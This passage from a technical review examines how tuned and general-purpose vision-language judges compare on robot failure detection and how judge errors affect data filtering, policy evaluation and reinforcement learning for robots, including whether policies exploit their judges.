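Lee and colleagues found that tuning cut the average error of their 8-billion-parameter model by about a quarter on RoboRewardBench. *Guardian* reports the best results so far on three unseen real-world benchmarks. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its judge, called FailSense above, transfers to new kinds of error and other simulators. Several explanations could reconcile these claims with the results above.

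Tuned judges are often tested on data from the same sources as their training data, which explains much of their improvement. RoboJev improved mainly on the robot and tasks it had trained on, and Guardian improved most on its developers' own recordings. Guardian's published scores are accurate. Navasardyan and colleagues got 74% on UR5-Fail, compared with the published 77%, and matched the published 85% on the edited BridgeData recordings.

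UR5-Fail counts as unseen because Guardian didn't train on it, but Guardian's developers collected it. In FailBench, the two sets from those developers contain only start and end images, while every other source has video. Guardian may have learned to compare a start image with an end image, which would help it judge a new robot from image pairs but not from video. The 30 REFLECT failures come from RoboFail, another of Guardian's three benchmarks, and Guardian caught only 9 of them. The developers' own RoboFail test may have used different questions, since Guardian also checks plans.

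Training on a data source doesn't always help much on that source, though. RoboReward was trained on RoboArena rollouts, but it beat its base model there by only one point in yes-or-no verdicts.

If a tuned judge has only learned to recognise how developers made their failures, it should beat its base model on constructed failures and lose to it on natural ones. The table below groups the scores for each source by the origin of the failures and shows the tuned judge's balanced accuracy minus the base model's. It leaves out one source because the origin of its failures is undocumented.

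| Tuned judge | Eight sources of natural failures | Four sources of staged or synthetic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | −5.5 | +10.8 |
| RoboReward-8B | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| ViFailback-8B | −9.8 | −5.1 |
| RoboFAC-7B | −2.9 | −7.0 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Only Guardian fits the prediction well, and most of its lead on constructed failures comes from its own edited recordings. RoboReward lost about as much on natural failures as on constructed ones. Natural failures don't explain why most of these judges did worse than their base models. Constructed failures can still inflate a score when the same procedure made both the training and the test examples.

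RoboReward returns a grade from 1 to 5, so testing it on yes-or-no verdicts requires a cut-off that it wasn't trained on. On a sample of 100 clips from RoboRewardBench itself, RoboReward and its base model both had a balanced accuracy of 71%, although RoboReward's average error on the full benchmark was much lower.

Both results can be right, because a more accurate score doesn't always change the success verdict. Suppose a failed attempt deserves a 2, the base model gives it a 4 and RoboReward gives it a 3. RoboReward's error is half as large, but if only a 5 counts as success, both models judge the attempt a failure. The sample also contains only clips with a true score of 2, 3 or 5, so it can't show improvements on attempts that deserve a 1 or a 4. It is also small enough that a real difference of a few points could go undetected.

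A judge can rank attempts fairly well but still classify them poorly if its cut-off for success is badly set. In Chen's tests on unseen laboratories and robots, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8%. A poor cut-off may also partly explain why RoboReward scored low. Its mistakes overlap most with those of RoboFAC and ViFailback, the two judges that nearly always answer "failure", which suggests that it rejected many successes.

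The cut-off can't be the full explanation, however. RoboFAC's dataset already includes questions about whether the attempt failed, and RoboJev's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was no better than its base model's on unfamiliar robots.

RoboReward scored 61.9%, well behind both versions of Qwen3-VL. The Instruct version, which answers directly, scored 67.5%, and the Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 69.1%. Comparing RoboReward with the Thinking version would be unfair, because Lee and colleagues started from a version that doesn't reason. But this accounts for little of the gap, since the Thinking version scored only 1.6 points higher than the Instruct version. More reasoning isn't clearly better either, since Gemma wrote longer explanations for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

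Tuning may make the model forget abilities that it needs for unfamiliar recordings. The best evidence comes from the smaller RoboJev, which has 4 billion weights. As Chen strengthened the correction from tuning, this model got better on the SO-101 but worse on unfamiliar robots. Its balanced accuracy on unseen laboratories and robots fell from 72.6% at a quarter of full strength to 61.4% at full strength.

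Forgetting could also explain the poor result without Chen's penalty. It can't explain the FailSense result, because PaliGemma2 was already performing at chance before fine-tuning.

FailSense was trained mainly for a different problem, in which the robot carries out the wrong task. It did best on the edited BridgeData recordings, where half of the failures involve the wrong object, scoring 64% compared with 58% for its base model. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 100 episodes, but a detector for wrong tasks may work as intended and still miss a slipped grasp.

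### How do tuned judges compare with current general-purpose models?

A laboratory can now also use a much stronger model than the base models above as its judge. Chen tested several of these stronger models, but gave them only four frames from the main camera. RoboJev received ten frames, plus final frames from any other cameras. The two rows for JEV-27B-VL give a rough idea of how much the extra frames help, although the prompt wording also changed.

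| Model | Main-camera frames | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unseen labs and robots, balanced accuracy | Unseen labs and robots, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 4 | 87.7% | 77.4% | 0.880 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
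| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.869 |

On the SO-101, RoboJev scored about 2 points higher than Astra, but the 95% interval runs from 1.6 points lower to 5.2 points higher. Astra and Sol each scored 96.3% on the two tasks that RoboJev hadn't trained on, above RoboJev's 92.5%, despite receiving fewer frames. On unseen laboratories and robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.028 higher than Astra's. The extra frames may explain most of that lead, since JEV-27B-VL scored 0.020 higher with them.

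Astra and Sol, two of the models compared with RoboJev, also supplied many of its training labels. On the 135 community videos, RoboJev got 93.3% right, Opus 94.1%, and Astra and Sol 92.6% each. These scores differ by only one or two videos.

RoboJev runs on a laboratory's own hardware for an estimated $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding the cost of handling video. This cost is a reason to avoid a commercial model, but not a reason to tune, because the untuned JEV-27B-VL is the same size and should cost about the same to run.

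General-purpose models did better than specialised judges in a newer test. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five robots, so its failures are all natural. They used $\tau_a$ to measure how well each judge's final scores ranked attempts at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.695, Claude Opus 5.5 0.646 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.601. The best specialised judge, the 27-billion-parameter Flora-Rewarder, scored 0.572, followed by Robometer at 0.473. RoboReward 4B scored 0.314.

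This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the commercial models are probably far larger than most of the judges. An untuned model can also look much worse than a tuned judge simply because of a poor prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 0.601 to 0.271 when it received shuffled frames, as in the GVL method.

*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve judging by splitting it into two VLM calls. The first describes the recording without being told the task, although it does get a list of objects to mention. The second receives the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores progress towards it. Hiding the instruction from the first call is meant to stop the model from describing what it expects to see.

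On Robometer's test of new scenes and robots, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a $\tau_a$ of 0.486 with a plain prompt and 0.626 with the method. Also with the method, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.734. Robometer's developers had reported 0.64 for their own judge on that test. Four people worked on both Robometer and *D&A*, so the result comes partly from Robometer's own developers.

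*D&A* also helps to explain the developers' gains. Its method, using the older Gemini 3 Flash, beat RoboReward on Robometer's test and Robometer on RoboReward's test, but only roughly matched each judge on the test from that judge's developers. The same caution applies to *D&A*'s own benchmark, where its method scored 0.67 and Robometer 0.56, especially since the benchmark has just 54 recordings.

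Tuned judges do have one advantage, in detecting misplaced objects. Liang and colleagues tested whether judges lower their progress scores when an attempt goes wrong partway through. General-purpose models often did so when the robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they lowered their scores hardly more often than they did in general. The specialised judges detected wrong placements more often, most clearly Robometer and a small judge called VLAC-2B, but every specialised judge still missed at least half of them. Robometer's training with mismatched instructions may have helped, though nobody has tested that directly.

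## Does a better judge produce a better robot policy?

In most experiments so far, the more accurate judge has led to the better policy. Robots that learned from tuned judges usually improved, sometimes a great deal. But the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because many of the real-robot results rest on 20 trials per policy and few experiments compare a tuned judge with its own base model.

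### What a judge's mistakes cost

Suppose a policy succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and a judge correctly labels 77% of both successes and failures, which equals the best balanced accuracy in FailBench. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 77 of the 100 successes and 207 of the 900 failures. Only 27% of the accepted attempts are real successes, and the measured success rate is 28%, nearly three times the true rate.

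In general, if the true success rate is $p$ and the judge's accuracy is $a_s$ on successes and $a_f$ on failures, the reported success rate $q$ and the share $s$ of accepted attempts that really succeeded are

$$q = p\,a_s + (1-p)(1-a_f) \qquad\qquad s = \frac{p\,a_s}{q}$$

For data filtering, $s$ matters most. The filter in the example raises the share of successes from 10% to 27%, but a policy that imitates the accepted attempts still learns mostly from failures. Improving the judge's accuracy on failures to 95% would raise the share to 63%, while improving its accuracy on successes to 95% would raise it only to 31%. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the original judge is good enough, since 97% of the attempts it accepts are successes. The filter therefore works worst for weak policies, which have the most to gain from it.

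For policy evaluation, the important number is $q$. With this judge, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 28% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 72% of the time. The better policy still comes out ahead, but the gap between them shrinks by almost half. A laboratory that knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{q-(1-a_f)}{a_s+a_f-1}$$

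This only works if the error rates apply to the policy being tested. Suppose policy A succeeds 10% of the time and fails in obvious ways, so the judge correctly labels 90% of its failures. Policy B succeeds 5% of the time but often comes close, so the judge correctly labels only 70% of its failures. If the judge also correctly labels 77% of each policy's successes, the measured success rates are 17% for A and 32% for B, which makes the worse policy look nearly twice as good.

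In reinforcement learning, random mistakes by the judge mostly slow the robot's learning, because behaviour that succeeds more often still earns more reward on average. Consistent mistakes can change what the robot learns. If the judge accepts one kind of failure 60% of the time, that failure earns an average reward of 0.6. A method that actually succeeds half the time, and is judged correctly, earns only 0.5, so the robot would learn to repeat the failure instead.

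When the judge misses a success, the robot doesn't learn a wrong movement, but it gets no credit for something it should repeat. This matters most early in training, when successes are rare. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces about four successes in 85 attempts, and this judge would probably miss one of them. A judge that always rejects one method of doing the task would also steer the robot away from that method, even if it is the best one.

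Lee and colleagues show Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 making both mistakes. In one recording, the gripper slips off to the side of a drawer that stays shut, and the model scores the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opens, and the model scores the attempt 2. When asked to describe the first recording, the model reported that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box, neither of which the recording clearly shows. It seems to have filled in what usually happens next.

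### Imitating the attempts that a judge accepts

For each task, Du and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the gear demonstrations that their tuned Flamingo accepted. Over 20 attempts each, the policies inserted the small, medium and large gears 55%, 65% and 70% of the time, and removed them 60%, 75% and 60% of the time. The judge evidently selected demonstrations well enough to train a working policy. Du and colleagues didn't compare these results with a policy trained on all the demonstrations, so it is unknown how much the selection helped.

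A harder test compared two judges. Nobody reset the gears between attempts, so other gears might already be on their pegs. In 100 attempts each at inserting the large gear, the policy trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded 30% of the time and the one trained on the purpose-built classifier's selection succeeded 33% of the time. The classifier was 4 percentage points more accurate than Flamingo on this task, but the experiment can't show whether that helped, because the 3-point difference between the policies has a 95% interval of about ±13 points.

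In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared a tuned judge with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge learned progress from elapsed time in recordings, without human labels of outcomes, so the comparison tests tuning on robot data rather than on human verdicts.

For each of four tasks on two robots, a policy already trained on demonstrations made 60 attempts, and each judge scored the same attempts. The researchers repeated the high-scoring attempts in the training data, cut others off shortly after their highest score, and discarded the rest. They then retrained the policy by imitation and tested each version in 60 trials.

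| Task | Before | Untuned judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Across all four tasks, the policy's success rate rose from 34% to 48% with the untuned judge and to 65% with the tuned one. The tuned judge's advantage is clear on the can and drawer tasks, where selecting data with the untuned judge left the policy worse than before. On the other two tasks, the difference between the judges could be due to chance.

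The judge may not deserve all the credit for the improvement on the tissue task. The original policy succeeded in 8% of trials, so its 60 practice attempts probably included only about five successes, yet retraining on either judge's selections raised the success rate to around 90%. Almost any sensible selection might have worked. Wu and colleagues don't report results for a policy retrained on all 60 attempts, or on the ones a person would have accepted. Either comparison would have helped show how much the judging itself contributed.

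Robometer has also worked as a filter for training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had each method pick the 100 segments that best matched an instruction from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing many different things. They then fine-tuned a copy of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on each selection. For stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, the policies trained on Robometer's selections succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those from the best alternative. The alternatives, which included RoboReward and two retrieval methods that aren't reward models, often found segments of the right task but let in more failed and clumsy ones. The ratio exaggerates the practical difference, since a few extra successes can multiply the alternatives' low success rates.

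### Judge accuracy and reinforcement learning in simulation

Lee and colleagues directly tested the relationship between reward model accuracy and policy performance in Robomimic, the simulated robot-arm tasks they had used to compare reward formats. They saved versions of a reward model at several stages of its training and included the untuned base model. They measured each version's average error on separate episodes, then used each to train policies until the policies stopped improving. Accuracy and final policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

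The relationship is strong, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The versions differed mainly in how much training they had received, the simulator supplied perfect labels, and the accuracy test used the same three tasks as the reinforcement learning. A judge's average error over 23 datasets from other laboratories may be a much weaker predictor of how well it trains one robot on one new task.

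The simulated experiments with Robometer isolate the effect of its training data and objectives. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained policies with three versions of Robometer: one trained only on progress, one that added comparisons, and the full version, which added failed attempts. Their ranking scores on unfamiliar tasks were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92, respectively. On two of those tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned fastest with the full version across five random seeds. They needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as policies rewarded only for success.

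The researchers chose these two tasks because a plain success reward eventually gets the policy to nearly 100% success. The experiment therefore shows that a better judge can speed up learning, but doesn't test whether it leads to a better final policy.

### Reinforcement learning on real robots

The WidowX experiments by Lee and colleagues are the only ones here that compare VLM judges with a human judge in reinforcement learning. Besides the toy monkey task, the robot had to learn to pull out a drawer. RoboReward wasn't trained on either setting, although its training data included thousands of episodes from the same type of arm. Both models scored each attempt from 1 to 5 when it ended. Each final policy was tested in 20 trials per task.

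| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. With 20 trials, the differences between sources of reward are less certain. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the two policies were equally good. On the monkey task, this probability is about 0.014 for RoboReward against Gemini, so RoboReward's lead is probably real. It is about 0.19 for the person against RoboReward, so the 25-point gap might be luck. On the drawer task, the probabilities for the same two comparisons are about 0.05 and 0.66.

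These tests account only for chance in the 20 trials. Repeating reinforcement learning on a real robot from scratch can also give different results, and Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs.

They point out that the two models rank in the same order here as on their benchmark, but with only two models, the orders would match half the time by chance. Comparing RoboReward with GPT-5 mini would have been more informative, because GPT-5 mini had a lower error on the benchmark's WidowX recordings (0.53 against 0.77). If benchmark accuracy predicts policy improvement, GPT-5 mini should train the better policy. Testing the untuned Qwen3-VL would also have helped, because without it the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

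Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward in a similar experiment, using a Franka arm and the policy $\pi_0$. One task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The other had two stages, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting on the lid.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
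| Corn in pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Training on the bowl task took about 40 minutes of robot time. There were again 20 trials, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the judges on the bowl task and 0.004 on the two-stage task. Robometer's advantage is likely on the bowl task and convincing on the two-stage task. The paper's summary figure, a success rate 2.5 times RoboReward's, is the average of the two tasks' ratios. Dividing the average success rates gives about 2.1.

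The gap may have been so large because the judges in this experiment also determined when an attempt ended. Robometer ended an attempt when its success probability passed 0.6, and RoboReward ended one when it gave a score of 5. In the two-stage task, the same verdict moved the robot on to the lid. Checking repeatedly gives a judge many chances to be wrong. With a 2% chance of a false success at each of 30 independent checks, it would cut short 45% of the attempts that were going to fail. Judging attempts in progress was harder for RoboReward, which had been trained to score only finished ones.

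Robometer also did well in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from stored recordings without further practice. It was used to train policies on a mixture of good and clumsy demonstrations from an SO-101 arm, an unfamiliar robot for which it had no local labels. On average across two tasks, these policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only for success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues think its five-level scores gave too little guidance and were often too high for clumsy demonstrations.

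### Comparing several judges on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues also used their judge for reinforcement learning, on long simulated tasks that the judge hadn't been trained on. For each judge they compared, they started from a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further with the same learning algorithm for about 768,000 steps. Most of the judges in the table returned a progress score every ten steps.

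| Source of reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward, untuned | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned, progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned, success or failure | 57.6% |
| Large Reward Model, success or failure | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward come in the same order as the judges do in Robometer's own test of how well they rank attempts, which fits the idea that better judges train better policies. The tuned progress judge also trained a policy 4.6 points better than its base model did. Tuning the success-or-failure judge didn't produce a better policy, but this fits too, because tuning had barely improved its accuracy in offline tests.

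All these differences are small. Even the simulator's own reward improved the policy by only 5 points, which left little room for judges to differ. Wu and colleagues trained one policy for each reward and tested it with five random seeds, and the results varied by 1 to 3 points between seeds. Repeating the training might change how the rewards rank. RoboReward was again judging unfinished attempts, and the policy trained on its rewards ended up slightly below where it started, but within the noise.

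### Choosing actions without retraining the policy

A judge can also improve a robot's behaviour while the policy stays the same. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to look at two images and pick the one that shows more progress. The robot then uses this judge, which they call a critic, before it moves:

1. The policy proposes 100 possible sequences of movements.
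2. A program keeps five that differ from one another.
3. A video model predicts what the camera would see at the end of each one.
4. The critic compares every pair of predicted images, and the robot carries out the movement that wins the most comparisons.

The critic's training pairs include a success and a failure from the same starting position, taken at the same point in each attempt. Because the objects start in the same places, the critic has to learn what the robot did wrong. In simulation, the failures came from the policy that the critic would later guide. On the real robot, people demonstrated the failures, so the real-robot results don't test training on a policy's own mistakes.

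On three real tasks with 50 trials each, successes rose from 23 to 32 for stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 for picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 for putting the brick in a bowl among other objects. The average gain is 11 percentage points, which Sudhakar and colleagues write as 11%, and the robot succeeded 40% more often. Chance could explain the gain on any single task, and the combined rise from 40 to 56 successes in 150 trials is borderline statistically significant. In a fourth task, pushing a bowl onto a mat, the overlap between bowl and target rose from 0.14 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

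The simulated gain was 5.9 percentage points, from 43.6% to 49.5% over 18 tasks. Twelve tasks improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The biggest gains were in closing an oven door, turning on a kettle and sliding a dishwasher rack. Four of the five tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere got worse, including one that fell from 89% to 76%.

Poor video predictions can't explain those losses, because the simulator itself rendered each outcome. The critic may have chosen badly. The second step may also have contributed to the losses, because keeping the five most varied proposals favours unusual movements, and a policy that already succeeds 89% of the time has little to gain from those.

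An experiment with a critic trained without examples of failure shows why overall accuracy can mislead. In a separate set of simulated tests, this critic chose the right image 89% of the time, compared with 94% for the full version, but its accuracy was 26% lower when comparing a success with a failure. The real robot picked up the brick in 12 of 50 attempts with this critic, compared with 11 with no critic and 16 with the full version. In the bowl task, this critic made no difference. The counts are small, but they suggest that a critic needs to be accurate on the mistakes the robot actually makes.

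When Sudhakar and colleagues always picked the best of the sampled movements, as a perfect critic would, the policy's success rate rose from 31% to 48%. In the remaining attempts, the policy didn't propose enough good movements for any judge to choose from. The method is also slow. Each time the robot plans a movement, it has to wait about 25 seconds for the video model to predict five outcomes on eight A100 GPUs.

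### Do policies learn to exploit the judge?

If a policy were learning to exploit its judge, the gap between the judge's scores and the true success rate would grow as training continued.

The closest evidence comes from the Franka experiments, where RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object. Each false success ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that this reinforced the wrong behaviour. The original policy already tended to move the wrong object, so the robot didn't have to discover a weakness in the judge. Even so, training with RoboReward raised success on the bowl task from 20% to 55%, so a judge with a known flaw can still improve a policy.

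Wu and colleagues compared their judges' scores with the simulator's on attempts made before and after reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.95 for the progress judge and from 0.66 to 0.80 for the success judge. If the policies had learned to fool the judges, agreement should have fallen. It probably rose because the trained policies reached clearly finished states more often, and such states are easier to judge. However, the comparison used only 80 attempts, and policies that improve by a few points have had little opportunity to exploit a judge's errors.

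The judge stayed fixed as the policy changed in all of this section's reinforcement learning experiments, which were run by Lee and colleagues (with RoboReward and Gemini); Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (with Robometer); and Wu and colleagues. The older classifier system from 2019 kept asking a person about new images during training, which gave it a defence these judges lack against being exploited by the policy.

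The learning method may have protected the real robots instead. In both the WidowX and the Franka experiments, reinforcement learning left the original policy unchanged and adjusted only the random noise that the policy turns into movements. The robot could therefore choose among movements the original policy could already produce, but it couldn't easily learn a strange new one that the judge mistakenly scored highly. A policy that can change all its weights, and trains for days instead of 40 minutes, would have many more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes.
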